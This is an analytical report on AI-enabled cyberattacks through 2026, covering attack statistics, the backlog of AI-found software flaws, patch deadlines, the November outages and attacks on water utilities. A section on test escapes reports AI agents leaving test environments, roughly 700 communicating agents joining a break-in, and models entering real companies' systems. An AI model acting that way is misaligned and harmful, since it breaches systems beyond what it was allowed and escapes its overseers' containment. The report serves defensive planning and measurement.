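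In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Booz Allen, probably referring to the same operation, says suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. Neither account gives details of how much of the work AI did. It's unclear whether the attackers used an open-weight model, because the program that runs an agent can be open source while the model it calls is closed, so the case is only weak evidence that attackers have moved to open models.

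The FBI's warning of 5 December about AI-enabled campaigns since October gave victims even less information. CISA had issued a guide to AI attack frameworks around 1 December. Official guidance is useful to defenders, but it is poor evidence of how many attacks have occurred, because an agency may publish it after one serious case or because it expects many.

By early October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. It is some evidence against predictions of an immediate wave of attacks. But a month is a short time if attackers need three to prepare, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran on a private machine.

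### Models that left their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face without a human attacker directing them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Other developers had similar incidents. Wired's *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) mentions cases that Anthropic and independent researchers disclosed within weeks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly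 discounted signs that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt to hide what they did. Meta and Google also confirmed incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

The victims in these cases were working companies, which partly answers the objection that AI models have succeeded only against targets built for testing. But nobody has reported how many real systems the agents tried and failed to enter, so the incidents show only that such break-ins are possible, not how often they would succeed. The incidents also arose at companies with the newest models and a great deal of computing power, and a criminal group may have neither.

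An attack can reach other organisations even if nobody has a motive to harm them. A test that goes wrong somewhere else could hit a small company that reasonably thinks no foreign government would bother with it. For developers, telling a model that it is in a simulation is no substitute for making sure that it is.

### Does the record show that attacks are accelerating?

From late 2025 to December 2026, reports of serious attacks became more frequent, and the AI systems in them seemed to do more by themselves. A planner has to decide which attacks to count before treating this as a trend. The table applies three possible definitions to the four best-described cases.

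| Case | Attacker used AI | AI did most of the work | Nobody directed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Yes | Yes, according to Anthropic | No |
| Mexican agencies, 2025–2026 | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No human attacker | Yes | Yes |
| Taiwan's government, August 2026 | Yes | Probably | Unclear |

Only the Hugging Face break-in clearly meets the strictest definition, and it was an accident. The broadest definition would also include every criminal who uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent email. CSIS describes malware from a Russian group that had AI built into it, but CrowdStrike judged that the AI did not make it meaningfully more effective. CSIS also describes North Korean workers who used AI to get jobs at Western technology companies under false names. Both could count as AI-enabled attacks, but neither involves a model breaking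 into anything.

The most quoted statistic comes from CrowdStrike, which, according to CSIS, reported that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. The wording seems to classify the attacker rather than the attack, so the figure could rise even if the number of attacks didn't. Suppose ten groups each carry out 100 attacks a year, and the number of groups known to use AI rises from three to six the next year. Attacks by AI-enabled groups would double from 300 to 600, while the total stayed at 1,000.

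Most of the evidence also comes from companies with a commercial interest in what they report. CrowdStrike, Dream and Booz Allen sell security products or services, so alarming findings can bring them customers. Anthropic's interests are mixed, because a disclosure shows that its monitoring caught an attacker but also that its product had helped them. The reports may still be accurate, but the published cases are not a representative sample, and it is hard to know which way they are skewed.

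Changes in detection could also make attacks appear to rise. After the Hugging Face break-in, other developers had reason to search their own logs for similar incidents, and a search may find old cases as well as new ones. A chart that plots attacks by disclosure date would then show a burst of attacks that had been spread over many months.

A move to open models would have the opposite effect. Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign because the attackers used its service, but Moonshot cannot monitor someone running K3.1 Pro on a private computer. Suppose that 80% of 100 attacks one year, and 30% of 200 attacks the next, use services whose developers detect them. Detected attacks would fall from 80 to 60 even though total attacks doubled. CSIS adds that AI can hide the language and coding habits that investigators use to identify attackers, which makes it harder to connect separate incidents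 to one group.

There are too few well-described cases for a statistical test. If four attacks occur over two years at a constant rate, the probability that at least three fall in the second year is 5/16, or 31%, so a rise from one to three would be weak evidence of growth. With 20 attacks, the probability that at least 15 fall in the second year is only about 2%. A rise from five to 15 would therefore be evidence of growth, but not of acceleration. Showing that growth is speeding up requires counts for at least three years, and CrowdStrike's 89% covers only one change between two years.

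Attackers have used AI in serious operations, and models can break into real systems by themselves. Tests show that models are becoming more capable, and attackers are very likely making some use of this. But we cannot tell from the published cases whether the number of attacks is growing faster than before.

Better data would settle much of this. A public body could take a random sample of all break-ins that investigators handle, including those with no sign of AI, and record for each attack when it began, which steps a model carried out, and how often a person intervened. Investigators could also re-examine stored evidence from older cases with today's methods, to separate a rise in attacks from a rise in detection. Developers of closed models could publish how many accounts they close for hacking per million active accounts, and say when they change their detection methods.

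Decoy computers would help measure how attackers use AI where no developer can see it. If researchers kept the same decoys online for several years and used the same method to recognise AI agents, a faster rise in the agents' share of visits would be evidence of acceleration. The decoys would mostly attract attackers who scan the internet for easy targets, so a government worried about espionage would still need the sample of real break-ins.

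## Patching faster: software flaws found by AI and the November 2026 outages

Defenders benefit from the months before attackers get a new model only if they use that time to fix flaws. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but people still do most of the work of confirming them and of writing and installing patches. During 2026, American and British agencies told organisations to patch their most exposed systems within days or even hours. Within one week in November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation system and the National Security Agency (NSA), and some people blamed hurried patching.

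### From discovery to an installed patch

When an AI model finds a possible flaw, somebody has to reproduce it, check that it is real and judge its severity before maintainers can start on a patch. In open-source projects, the maintainers are often volunteers.

The table tracks the flaws that Anthropic has been finding in open-source software with Mythos Preview and its other models, from discovery to the installation of patches. The counts come from the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November.

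| Step | Typical duration | Flaws that had got this far |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | One night in some of Anthropic's tests | 37,966 candidates |
| Review by outside security firms | No published average | 6,376 reviewed, 6,009 of them real |
| Report to maintainers | No published average | 5,087, of which 3,225 skipped the outside review |
| Repair and release | Two weeks for serious flaws, as of May | 629 |
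| Installation by users | 43 days (median for 2025) | Unknown |

The two-week average repair time comes from Anthropic's May update. The 43-day installation time comes from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) cites. Both figures are probably too short, because they seem to cover only completed fixes. In May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, so the repair average has to leave out the 455 that were still open. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the 43 days presumably covers only that 26%.

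By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if the maintainers finish early. If users install these patches at the pace Verizon measured, the typical user finishes two days before the details come out, and nearly half of those who ever install the patch do so after that. Attackers can see what the patch changed even before the details are published by comparing the old and new versions of the program.

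### Where the Glasswing flaws are stuck

Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report. By November, more than 28,000 candidates had neither been reviewed by outside firms nor gone straight to maintainers. Even if the firms did all their reviewing after Project Glasswing began in April, they would need about two and a half years to review the rest at the same pace.

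But faster review alone would not make users much safer, because it would send more flaws to maintainers who are already far behind on fixing them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which relayed the dashboard's text to a security mailing list, lists 1,596 flaws reported by Anthropic and 97 patched by maintainers as of 22 May. Over the next five months or so, the number reported grew by about 650 a month and the number patched by about 100. The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic as early as May to send reports more slowly.

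Some of these flaws can reasonably wait. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic also says it probably misses some repairs, because maintainers can fix a flaw without announcing it.

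Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that about five months into the project, Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 fixed flaws while its dashboard showed 421. The mismatch gives some support to Schneier's complaint in May that there was "something fishy about the data". Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that more than 90% of reviewed findings were real, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This objection is weaker, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a real flaw counts as a true positive even if somebody else had already reported it. Even by the dashboard's count, maintainers had fixed less than 2% of the 26,153 findings Anthropic had at the time.

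Companies that repair their own software can move much faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that finds flaws and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks using a publicly available model. Anthropic says this is because they were fixing their own code and did not have to go through volunteers. If so, paying for more maintainers would probably help open-source software more than finding flaws faster.

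### Why the time to exploit can be negative

Time to exploit usually means the time between a flaw becoming public and its first known use in an attack. Google's researchers instead count the days from the patch's release to the first known attack, and average them across the flaws that attackers used. A zero-day counts as a negative number because the attack came before the patch. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the average for 2025 at −7 days. It was −1 day in 2024 and 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

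Suppose attackers use ten flaws in a year. They start using six of them ten days after the patch and the other four 30 days before it. The average is

**(6 × 10 − 4 × 30) / 10 = −6 days**

even though users had ten days to install most of the patches. If five of the next year's ten flaws are zero-days, the average falls to −10 days without attackers getting any faster. Better detective work can lower it too, by showing that a known zero-day attack began earlier than anyone thought.

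Patching can still help when the average is negative. In 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint, which companies use to share documents, before a patch existed. Three more groups exploited it after the patch came out. A company that patched immediately was protected from the three later groups, but it still had to check whether one of the early groups had already got in.

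Rapid7 (2026), another security company, instead counts the days from a flaw's publication until CISA, the American cyber agency, adds it to a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The median fell from 8.5 days to five in 2025, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. The mean is much higher because a few flaws take months to reach the catalogue. These figures are rarely if ever negative, since CISA lists flaws by their public identifiers. Part of the fall could come from CISA confirming attacks more quickly.

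Organisations that take 43 days to install a patch are more than five weeks late compared with the five-day median. Neither dataset covers 2026, so they cannot show how Mythos and its rivals have affected the time to exploit. Attackers also ignore most flaws. Rapid7 confirmed attacks on 146 newly published serious flaws in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, but attackers still exploited only 0.8% of published flaws. An organisation that could identify the flaws attackers will exploit would have far fewer to patch urgently.

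### Shorter deadlines for a few flaws

CISA created its catalogue in 2021 and ordered civilian federal agencies to fix every flaw in it. Tenable says agencies had 14 days to fix newer flaws and six months to fix older ones. On 5 December 2026, the catalogue held 1,814 flaws with repair deadlines, 75 of which had fallen in the previous 60 days, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*.

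On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced the flat deadlines with ones based on risk. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline depends on whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether an attack can be fully automated, and how much control it gives the attacker. The table shows six of the combinations, as Tenable and Cybersecurity Dive describe them.

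| Known attacks | Reachable from the internet | Can be automated | Control gained | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Yes or no | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | No | Partial | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| No | No | Yes | Partial | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Partial | Next system upgrade |

Agencies have to meet these deadlines from 7 December, but CISA was already setting some short ones. On Tuesday 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported an order covering PHP, a programming language that runs many websites.

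The directive lets agencies put off fixing many flaws, though its three-day deadline got most of the attention. When CISA tried the rules at one large agency, only 1% of the flaws needed fixing within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

Three days may still be too short for some flaws, because software makers sometimes need longer to write a patch. An agency would then have to disconnect the system. Cybersecurity Dive also points out that many agencies have small security teams and do not fully know what equipment they have. CISA's Chris Butera said agencies should be able to meet the deadline and that CISA would help those that struggled.

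The directive does not bind private companies, but it already affects some of them. FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for the US government, moved the date when its own new patching rules become mandatory from June 2027 to 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). Suppliers that don't comply after 7 March 2027 will lose their certificates. Unless they have evidence to the contrary, suppliers must also assume that attackers can automate an exploit.

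Britain relies more on advice. The Cyber Essentials certificate requires companies to install critical and high-risk fixes within 14 days. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now says to patch internet-facing systems within hours, according to Adkins in *How quickly should you install security updates?* A company can therefore keep its certificate while taking two weeks to install a patch that the NCSC wants installed the same day. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC also wants organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, which would leave fewer to patch urgently.

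### What happens when patches arrive twice as fast

AI is already increasing the number of patches operators have to install. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software in about a month. One of them, Palo Alto Networks, put more than five times as many patches as usual into a single release. In May, the NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) warned organisations to expect fixes for decades of neglected problems. The Record reported that the NCSC advised starting with internet-facing systems and installing updates automatically where possible.

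If a patches arrive each month and staff can install c, a backlog that starts at B₀ grows over t months to

**B = B₀ + (a − c) × t**

as long as a is larger than c. If staff install patches in order of arrival, a new one waits B/c months. Suppose a hospital receives patches for 100 serious flaws a month and has enough staff to test and install 110. It has no backlog, and then the number of patches doubles.

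| Situation | Arrivals per month | Capacity per month | Backlog after a year | Wait for a new patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 100 | 110 | 0 | Days |
| Arrivals double | 200 | 110 | 1,080 | 9.8 months |
| Arrivals double, capacity rises by half | 200 | 165 | 420 | 2.5 months |
| Arrivals double, 60% wait for an upgrade | 80 | 110 | 0, plus 1,440 postponed | Days |

A hospital with 10% spare capacity goes from no backlog to a ten-month wait within a year. Increasing its staff by 50% helps a lot, but the backlog still grows.

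Ranking by exposure changes which patches wait but not how many the hospital installs. If the hospital's flaws resembled those in CISA's trial, two of the 200 each month would need a patch within three days. If the hospital patched in order of arrival, those two would eventually wait almost ten months like the rest. Putting them first takes up two of the 110 places, so the other patches wait only slightly longer.

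The last row of the table looks optimistic because it depends on the 1,440 postponed flaws staying harmless, and some will not. If attackers start using one, its deadline shortens at once. Recent models are also better at linking several flaws into one attack, so a flaw that gives little control by itself could still be a useful step. Ranking works only if the hospital knows which of its machines can be reached from the internet. CISA publishes the answers to its other three questions for every flaw, but each organisation has to work out its own exposure.

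### The outages of November 2026

The outages came while organisations were under this pressure to patch quickly. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine between 12 and 17 November, including smaller ones at United Airlines, Marriott, Workday and Anthropic. The table covers the five most prominent, with details from Hochstein and from *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

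| Date | Organisation | What happened | Did security patching cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email, Teams and Copilot failed worldwide | Not established; Microsoft partly blamed a server upgrade |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A network fault grounded flights for hours | Not established |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Banking delays | Not established |
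| 17 November | NSA | Systems outage | Yes, according to the director of national intelligence |
| 17 November | Apple | Online services failed | Not established |

The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI. The upgrade Microsoft mentioned changed working systems, as a security patch does, but that does not show that the upgrade was rushed or made for security reasons.

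Several people suspected a wider connection. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner blamed a rush to patch software. Hochstein cites reports that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told Congress the outages were related to fixing vulnerabilities, but found explicit reporting of patching work only in the NSA's case. The executives may know more than they have said publicly, but they also have a reason to prefer this explanation, since urgent security work sounds better than an ordinary mistake.

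Gioino reports that Downdetector, a website where people report outages, received 6.4 million reports from the United States that week, but its research chief saw "a bit of a coincidence" and said the trend was falling. The number of reports depends mostly on how many people use a service, so one failure at Microsoft can produce more reports than dozens of failures at smaller companies.

That leaves one outage that an official has attributed to patching. It shows that rushed patching can cause an outage even at an agency with a great deal of technical expertise. How often this happens is unknown, because nobody has published how many organisations installed urgent patches that week without trouble.

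### Patch now or test first

Testing a patch makes an outage less likely but gives attackers more time. Suppose an untested patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage, and a week of testing cuts that to 0.2%. If an outage costs $1 million, testing saves $8,000 on average. If a break-in costs $10 million, a week's delay costs more than that whenever the daily chance of a break-in is above

**$8,000 / (7 × $10 million) ≈ 0.011%**

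or about one in 8,750. These numbers are invented, but the comparison shows why one deadline cannot suit every system. An internet-facing server with a flaw that attackers are exploiting automatically probably faces a much higher daily risk, so its owner should patch at once. An internal machine with a flaw that nobody has used may well be below the threshold, so testing first is the better choice. CISA's directive follows much the same reasoning.

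The balance is different for a company such as Microsoft, because a faulty update can stop work at thousands of its customers on the same day. It can reduce the risk without waiting a week by updating 1% of its machines, watching them for an hour or two and then continuing. If the update is faulty, most customers never get it. Smaller organisations can do the same with a few of their own computers if they can restore the previous version quickly.

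Operators can also give themselves more time to patch by making a flaw harder to reach. Under CISA's directive, an agency that takes a system off the public internet gets a longer deadline. FedRAMP lets cloud suppliers block the route to a flaw first and install the patch later. Cutting off outside access can interrupt a service, but staff can usually plan for that and reverse it, and they can then test the patch properly. It may also be the only quick protection for equipment that nobody can patch within days, such as the controllers in a water plant.

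## Water and power utilities: the 2026 attacks and how operators plan

A water company that cannot patch a pump controller within days usually cannot replace it within a year either. In late July 2026, attackers locked operators out of such controllers at water utilities in several American states, and some of those utilities lost water pressure. Over the next three months, security companies published tests in which AI models planned attacks on industrial equipment or helped carry them out. These tests are a separate development from the July attacks, which did not require AI.

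### Why operational technology changes slowly

Suppose the water in a town's tank must stay between three and five metres deep. A sensor measures the depth and sends it to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, sturdy computer that runs the same short program many times a second. The controller starts a pump when the water drops below three metres and stops it when the water reaches five. An operator miles away can watch this on a screen and change the two limits. Power stations and factories use the same kind of controller for valves, burners and conveyor belts.

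If a pump controller fails, a tank may overflow or taps may run dry, so operators care more about keeping the controller running than about keeping its software current. A controller that works may stay in service for 20 years, long after its maker has stopped issuing updates.

Replacing a controller means stopping the equipment it controls. If a plant has 40 controllers and can replace five on each of two shutdown nights a year, the job takes four years, even if it is fully funded from the start.

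Testing is risky too. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack could disrupt a service. A security scan can do the same, so a plant engineer may refuse one that would barely affect an office network.

Some equipment is so rare that few companies make security products for it. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security says in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) that there might be only 12 of a given system in the world, all of them critical to one town. Rarity also used to deter attackers, because learning an unfamiliar system took a lot of work for one target, but AI reduces that work.

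Many operators are also short of staff and money. The United States has 152,000 public water systems, which often lack defences, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. In a small town, the person responsible for the computers may also repair the pumps.

### What the attackers hit

American agencies had been tracking attacks on controllers in water systems and in energy and government facilities since at least March. They believed the group responsible was affiliated with Iran, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). The agencies issued technical details on 7 April, which happened to be the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They published an update on 22 July, which is available from the FBI's internet crime centre (IC3, 2026).

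The largest known wave began four days later. A "coordinated cyberattack" targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July (Vicens, 2026, *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*). The state's IT agency knew of no city asking residents to change how they used water.

Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), by the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees drinking water. The reported effects included flooding and loss of pressure. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so a town may tell residents to boil their water even if nobody has tampered with the treatment process. Some utilities issued such notices and switched to running their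 equipment by hand, according to Lyngaas's *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (2026).

By 4 August, sources had told reporters of possible intrusions into water systems in at least 12 states. However, ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) found no widespread disruption to water supply or treatment.

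Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes a later CISA statement that attackers had targeted "over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the sector in July. SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* reported this as a count of utilities. The two numbers could differ because one utility can own several systems. CISA's wording also does not mean that every attack succeeded. A hundred systems would be about one in 1,500 nationally, but every system in CISA's count was reachable from the internet, so the risk for a utility with exposed equipment was much higher than that ratio.

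Reports of attacks on energy and farming came from a different warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), which NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published on 19 August. It lists energy, water, food and agriculture, chemicals, manufacturing and commercial buildings as the main targets. The attackers were scouting these sites and developing tools. The agencies warned that a successful attack could damage equipment or endanger staff, but did not report that either had happened.

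In Britain, Iran-backed hackers broke into a power plant at about the time the American attacks began, prompting a four-day shutdown. The Telegraph reported this on 22 August, according to *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026). The shutdown did not affect the country's wider power supply. The type of plant and the devices the hackers reached remained unknown.

| Activity | Reported harm | Evidence that attackers used AI |
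|---|---|---|
| Attacks on American water utilities, from late July | Lost pressure, flooding, boil-water notices | None in the July notices from CISA, the FBI and the EPA |
| Scouting of Siemens controllers, August warning | None reported | Five agencies say AI wrote the attack scripts |
| British power plant, summer 2026 | Four-day shutdown | Not established |
| Water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, January | Break-in to the office network | The security company Dragos says the attacker used Claude |

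### How much AI had to do with it

The July attacks fit a much older pattern. Help Net Security reports that the group the agencies had been following since March did not need an exploit, because it could connect to controllers open to the internet. According to *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026), many of the controllers hit in July were connected to a cellular modem with no firewall in between. A utility that started isolating remote access on the day of the April warning had 110 days before the attacks in Minnesota, well over the two months the work might take.

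The August warning is much better evidence of AI use. The five agencies said attackers were using AI to write scripts for Siemens controllers from public information, and that this was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required". The agencies did not name the attackers, and *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) describes them as unidentified.

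Nobody has shown that an AI-written script caused any town to lose water pressure, though news reports tended to connect the scripts to the attacks on American water systems. Sabin wrote that the AI-written script targeted a device that had played a key role in those attacks, which is true of PLCs in general. But the FBI had seen the July attacks only on Rockwell Automation controllers, and the scripts were for Siemens controllers.

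On 30 November, Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, reported that an Iran-linked group called CyberAv3ngers had spent 18 months building tools for several manufacturers' controllers. The group's targets included American water utilities and the British energy sector, according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026). This makes it more plausible that one group was behind both campaigns. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) also describes the attacks as months in the making. If Unit 42 is right about the 18 months, the preparations began well before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos.

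The clearest account of an attacker using AI inside a utility comes from Mexico. Alspach reports that in January an attacker broke into the office network of the water utility serving the Monterrey area, then used Claude to investigate it. Claude helped identify a gateway to industrial equipment and the system that managed it. An experienced engineer could have identified both, but the attacker may not have had one.

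Doc McConnell, a former CISA branch chief now at the security company Finite State, told Alspach that AI mainly lets attackers carry out ordinary attacks faster and in greater numbers. If so, small utilities have the most to worry about, since attackers previously had little reason to spend weeks on any one of them. On 4 December, Geller (2026) reported in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* that a prolific group had returned to these sectors with greater capabilities.

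Suppliers can also expose utilities to attack. The FBI and the EPA noticed that several victims had similar network setups provided by outside companies, so an attacker who understood one might be able to get into others. In late August, hackers leaked nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, a water-sector supplier. Barracuda, a ransomware group that says it works for profit, claimed responsibility. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs told SC Media that an attacker could use an AI model to turn such files into tools tailored to one manufacturer's equipment. There is no report that anyone has done so, but the leak could put a utility at risk even if nobody has breached its own network.

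### Tests on industrial equipment

Frenos, a company that sells security products for industrial systems, tested how well 10 AI models could plan attacks on such systems. Sabin reports that the company ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts to construct a complete plan. The researchers gave each model an objective and information about possible targets, and the model had to work out the steps to reach the objective. Frenos did not name the models.

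| Models | Successful attack plans |
|---|---|
| Three best performers | Roughly 90% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three others that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

The open-weight result matters most for utilities because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released. At a 36.2% success rate per attempt, five independent attempts would produce at least one successful plan about 89% of the time, though retrying usually helps less than that. The attacker would also have to recognise which plan was right.

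That model's lead over the three frontier models is less certain. If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made about 250, which gives the 36.2% a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. The best of the three is 4.3 points lower, so the difference could be chance. The gap between 36% and 90% is too large to be chance, and suggests either that the best models know much more about industrial equipment or that the others refused more often. Outsiders cannot tell which without the models' names.

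An attacker needs more than a correct plan. In a hypothetical case where the plan is correct 90% of the time, the attacker gets into the network 20% of the time, and the operator fails to stop the attack 30% of the time, the whole operation succeeds in about 5% of attempts. A 90% score for planning may therefore mean little for a well-protected plant, but the attackers in July found some plants without such protection. Frenos's co-founder, Harry Thomas, also said the company had used a fairly simple setup and that better tools might have improved the scores.

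In a test on real equipment published in September, researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt a working exploit for one controller made by WAGO, a German manufacturer, to another controller model. Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, reports that the work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars and ultimately ruined the device. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, notes that water utilities are among the users of such controllers.

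Whether the ruined controller counts as a failure depends on the attacker's goal. A spy who wanted to stay hidden would have failed, but someone who only wanted to stop the pumps might have been satisfied, and the utility would need a new controller. Forescout spent hundreds of dollars, even though it started with an exploit that already worked. That is about 100 times the cost in Wieczorek's remark that studying an obscure system now takes "$3 and three minutes", though either sum is trivial for a government.

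Booz Allen went further in October. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, reports that frontier models got into industrial control networks and manipulated physical equipment in just over 16 minutes. This is stronger evidence than Frenos's plans, because equipment moved. The speed also affects how a utility should organise its response, since an alarm alone will not stop such an attack if the engineer on call lives half an hour away.

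All three companies sell security products or services. But AISI, which sells nothing, found something similar in the spring, when Mythos Preview completed the institute's Cooling Tower simulation.

### Measures worth taking under any forecast

Some protections are cheap, quick and effective whether or not attackers use AI, so a utility can start on them without deciding whose forecast to believe. The most urgent is to take controllers off the public internet. CISA (2026) told operators of every size to do this as soon as possible and to route any remote access they still need through a secure gateway.

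CISA warned that the attackers were reaching cellular modems that operators, vendors or installers had put in and may never have documented, so even a utility with a good security team might not know about all of them. To find them, somebody has to visit the pumping stations and look in the cabinets. Utilities can also check their phone bills, because somebody is paying for each modem's SIM card.

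Separating the office network from the plant network is harder, but it limits the damage when an employee opens a malicious email. The Monterrey attacker started in the office network and looked for a way into the plant network. Without a direct route between the two, an attacker has to find another way in. Some data usually still has to leave the plant, for billing or reports to regulators. The August advisory suggests one-way gateways for this, which let data out but nothing back in.

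CISA recommended keeping a clean copy of each controller's program in case attackers change the password. Operators should keep a copy offline, where an intruder cannot alter it, and check it before using it, because restoring a backup made after the break-in would put the attacker's changes back. One organisation told the FBI it had found altered programs at several of its sites.

If everything else fails, staff have to run the equipment by hand. The FBI and the EPA found that the ability to do this was one factor in how badly an attack affected a utility, and they advised operators to practise. Practice also shows whether a utility has enough staff. If it has 12 pumping stations and each needs a half-hour visit every four hours, including the drive, that is 72 visits and 36 hours of work a day, or four and a half eight-hour shifts. A utility with three operators could manage this for a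 few days with overtime, but not for a month. It needs an agreement to borrow staff from neighbouring towns, preferably ones with a different installer, since towns that share its installer might be under attack too.

### Measures that wait for a trigger

Other protections are too expensive or disruptive for a utility to keep in place all the time, such as staffing the control room overnight or shutting off all remote access, including the manufacturer's. Operators can prepare these measures and decide in advance what event will trigger them.

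In the HSToday article *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, David Mussington, who ran infrastructure security at CISA until January 2024, proposed a capability threshold for government policy. He wrote that frontier models completed an average of 1.3 of the seven steps in realistic industrial attacks, and that governments should move from monitoring to active defence when models reached four. He wanted officials to set the threshold before models crossed it.

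That may already have been too late. Mussington's figures resemble results from Cooling Tower, which also has seven steps. Mythos Preview completed all seven in three of ten attempts. If one good attempt is enough, it has crossed his threshold. If he meant the average, the ten attempts would have to total 40 steps. The three complete attempts account for 21, so the other seven would need about 2.7 steps each. The people who write a trigger have to specify whether it applies to the best attempt or the average, or they will argue about that when they should be acting.

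A trigger also has to specify how much computing power the model may use. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that each tenfold increase in the computing power spent on an attempt improved performance by roughly the same amount, without leveling off. A tester with a small budget might therefore report that a model is below the threshold when a well-funded attacker could get results above it from the same model.

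A utility has to complete its response in the time left after the trigger. Open-weight models recently took about five months to match a closed model's ability to build exploits. If the lag is the same for industrial attacks, and attackers need another three months to put a model to use, a utility might set triggers like these.

| Trigger | Time left | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model completes a named industrial test | About 8 months | Order spare controllers, finish separating the networks |
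| An open-weight model completes the same test | About 3 months | Start overnight monitoring, run a full day by hand |
| An agency reports attacks on a controller the utility owns | None | Shut off remote access that day, compare programs with clean copies |

The last row matters most. AI test scores could not have predicted the July attacks, because the attackers weren't waiting for a better model. Operators could have used the 22 July update as a trigger, and it gave the towns in Minnesota four days to act. A utility manager who needed the council's approval to cut off remote access would probably not have got it in time. Managers should therefore get permission and money for the response when they agree on the trigger.

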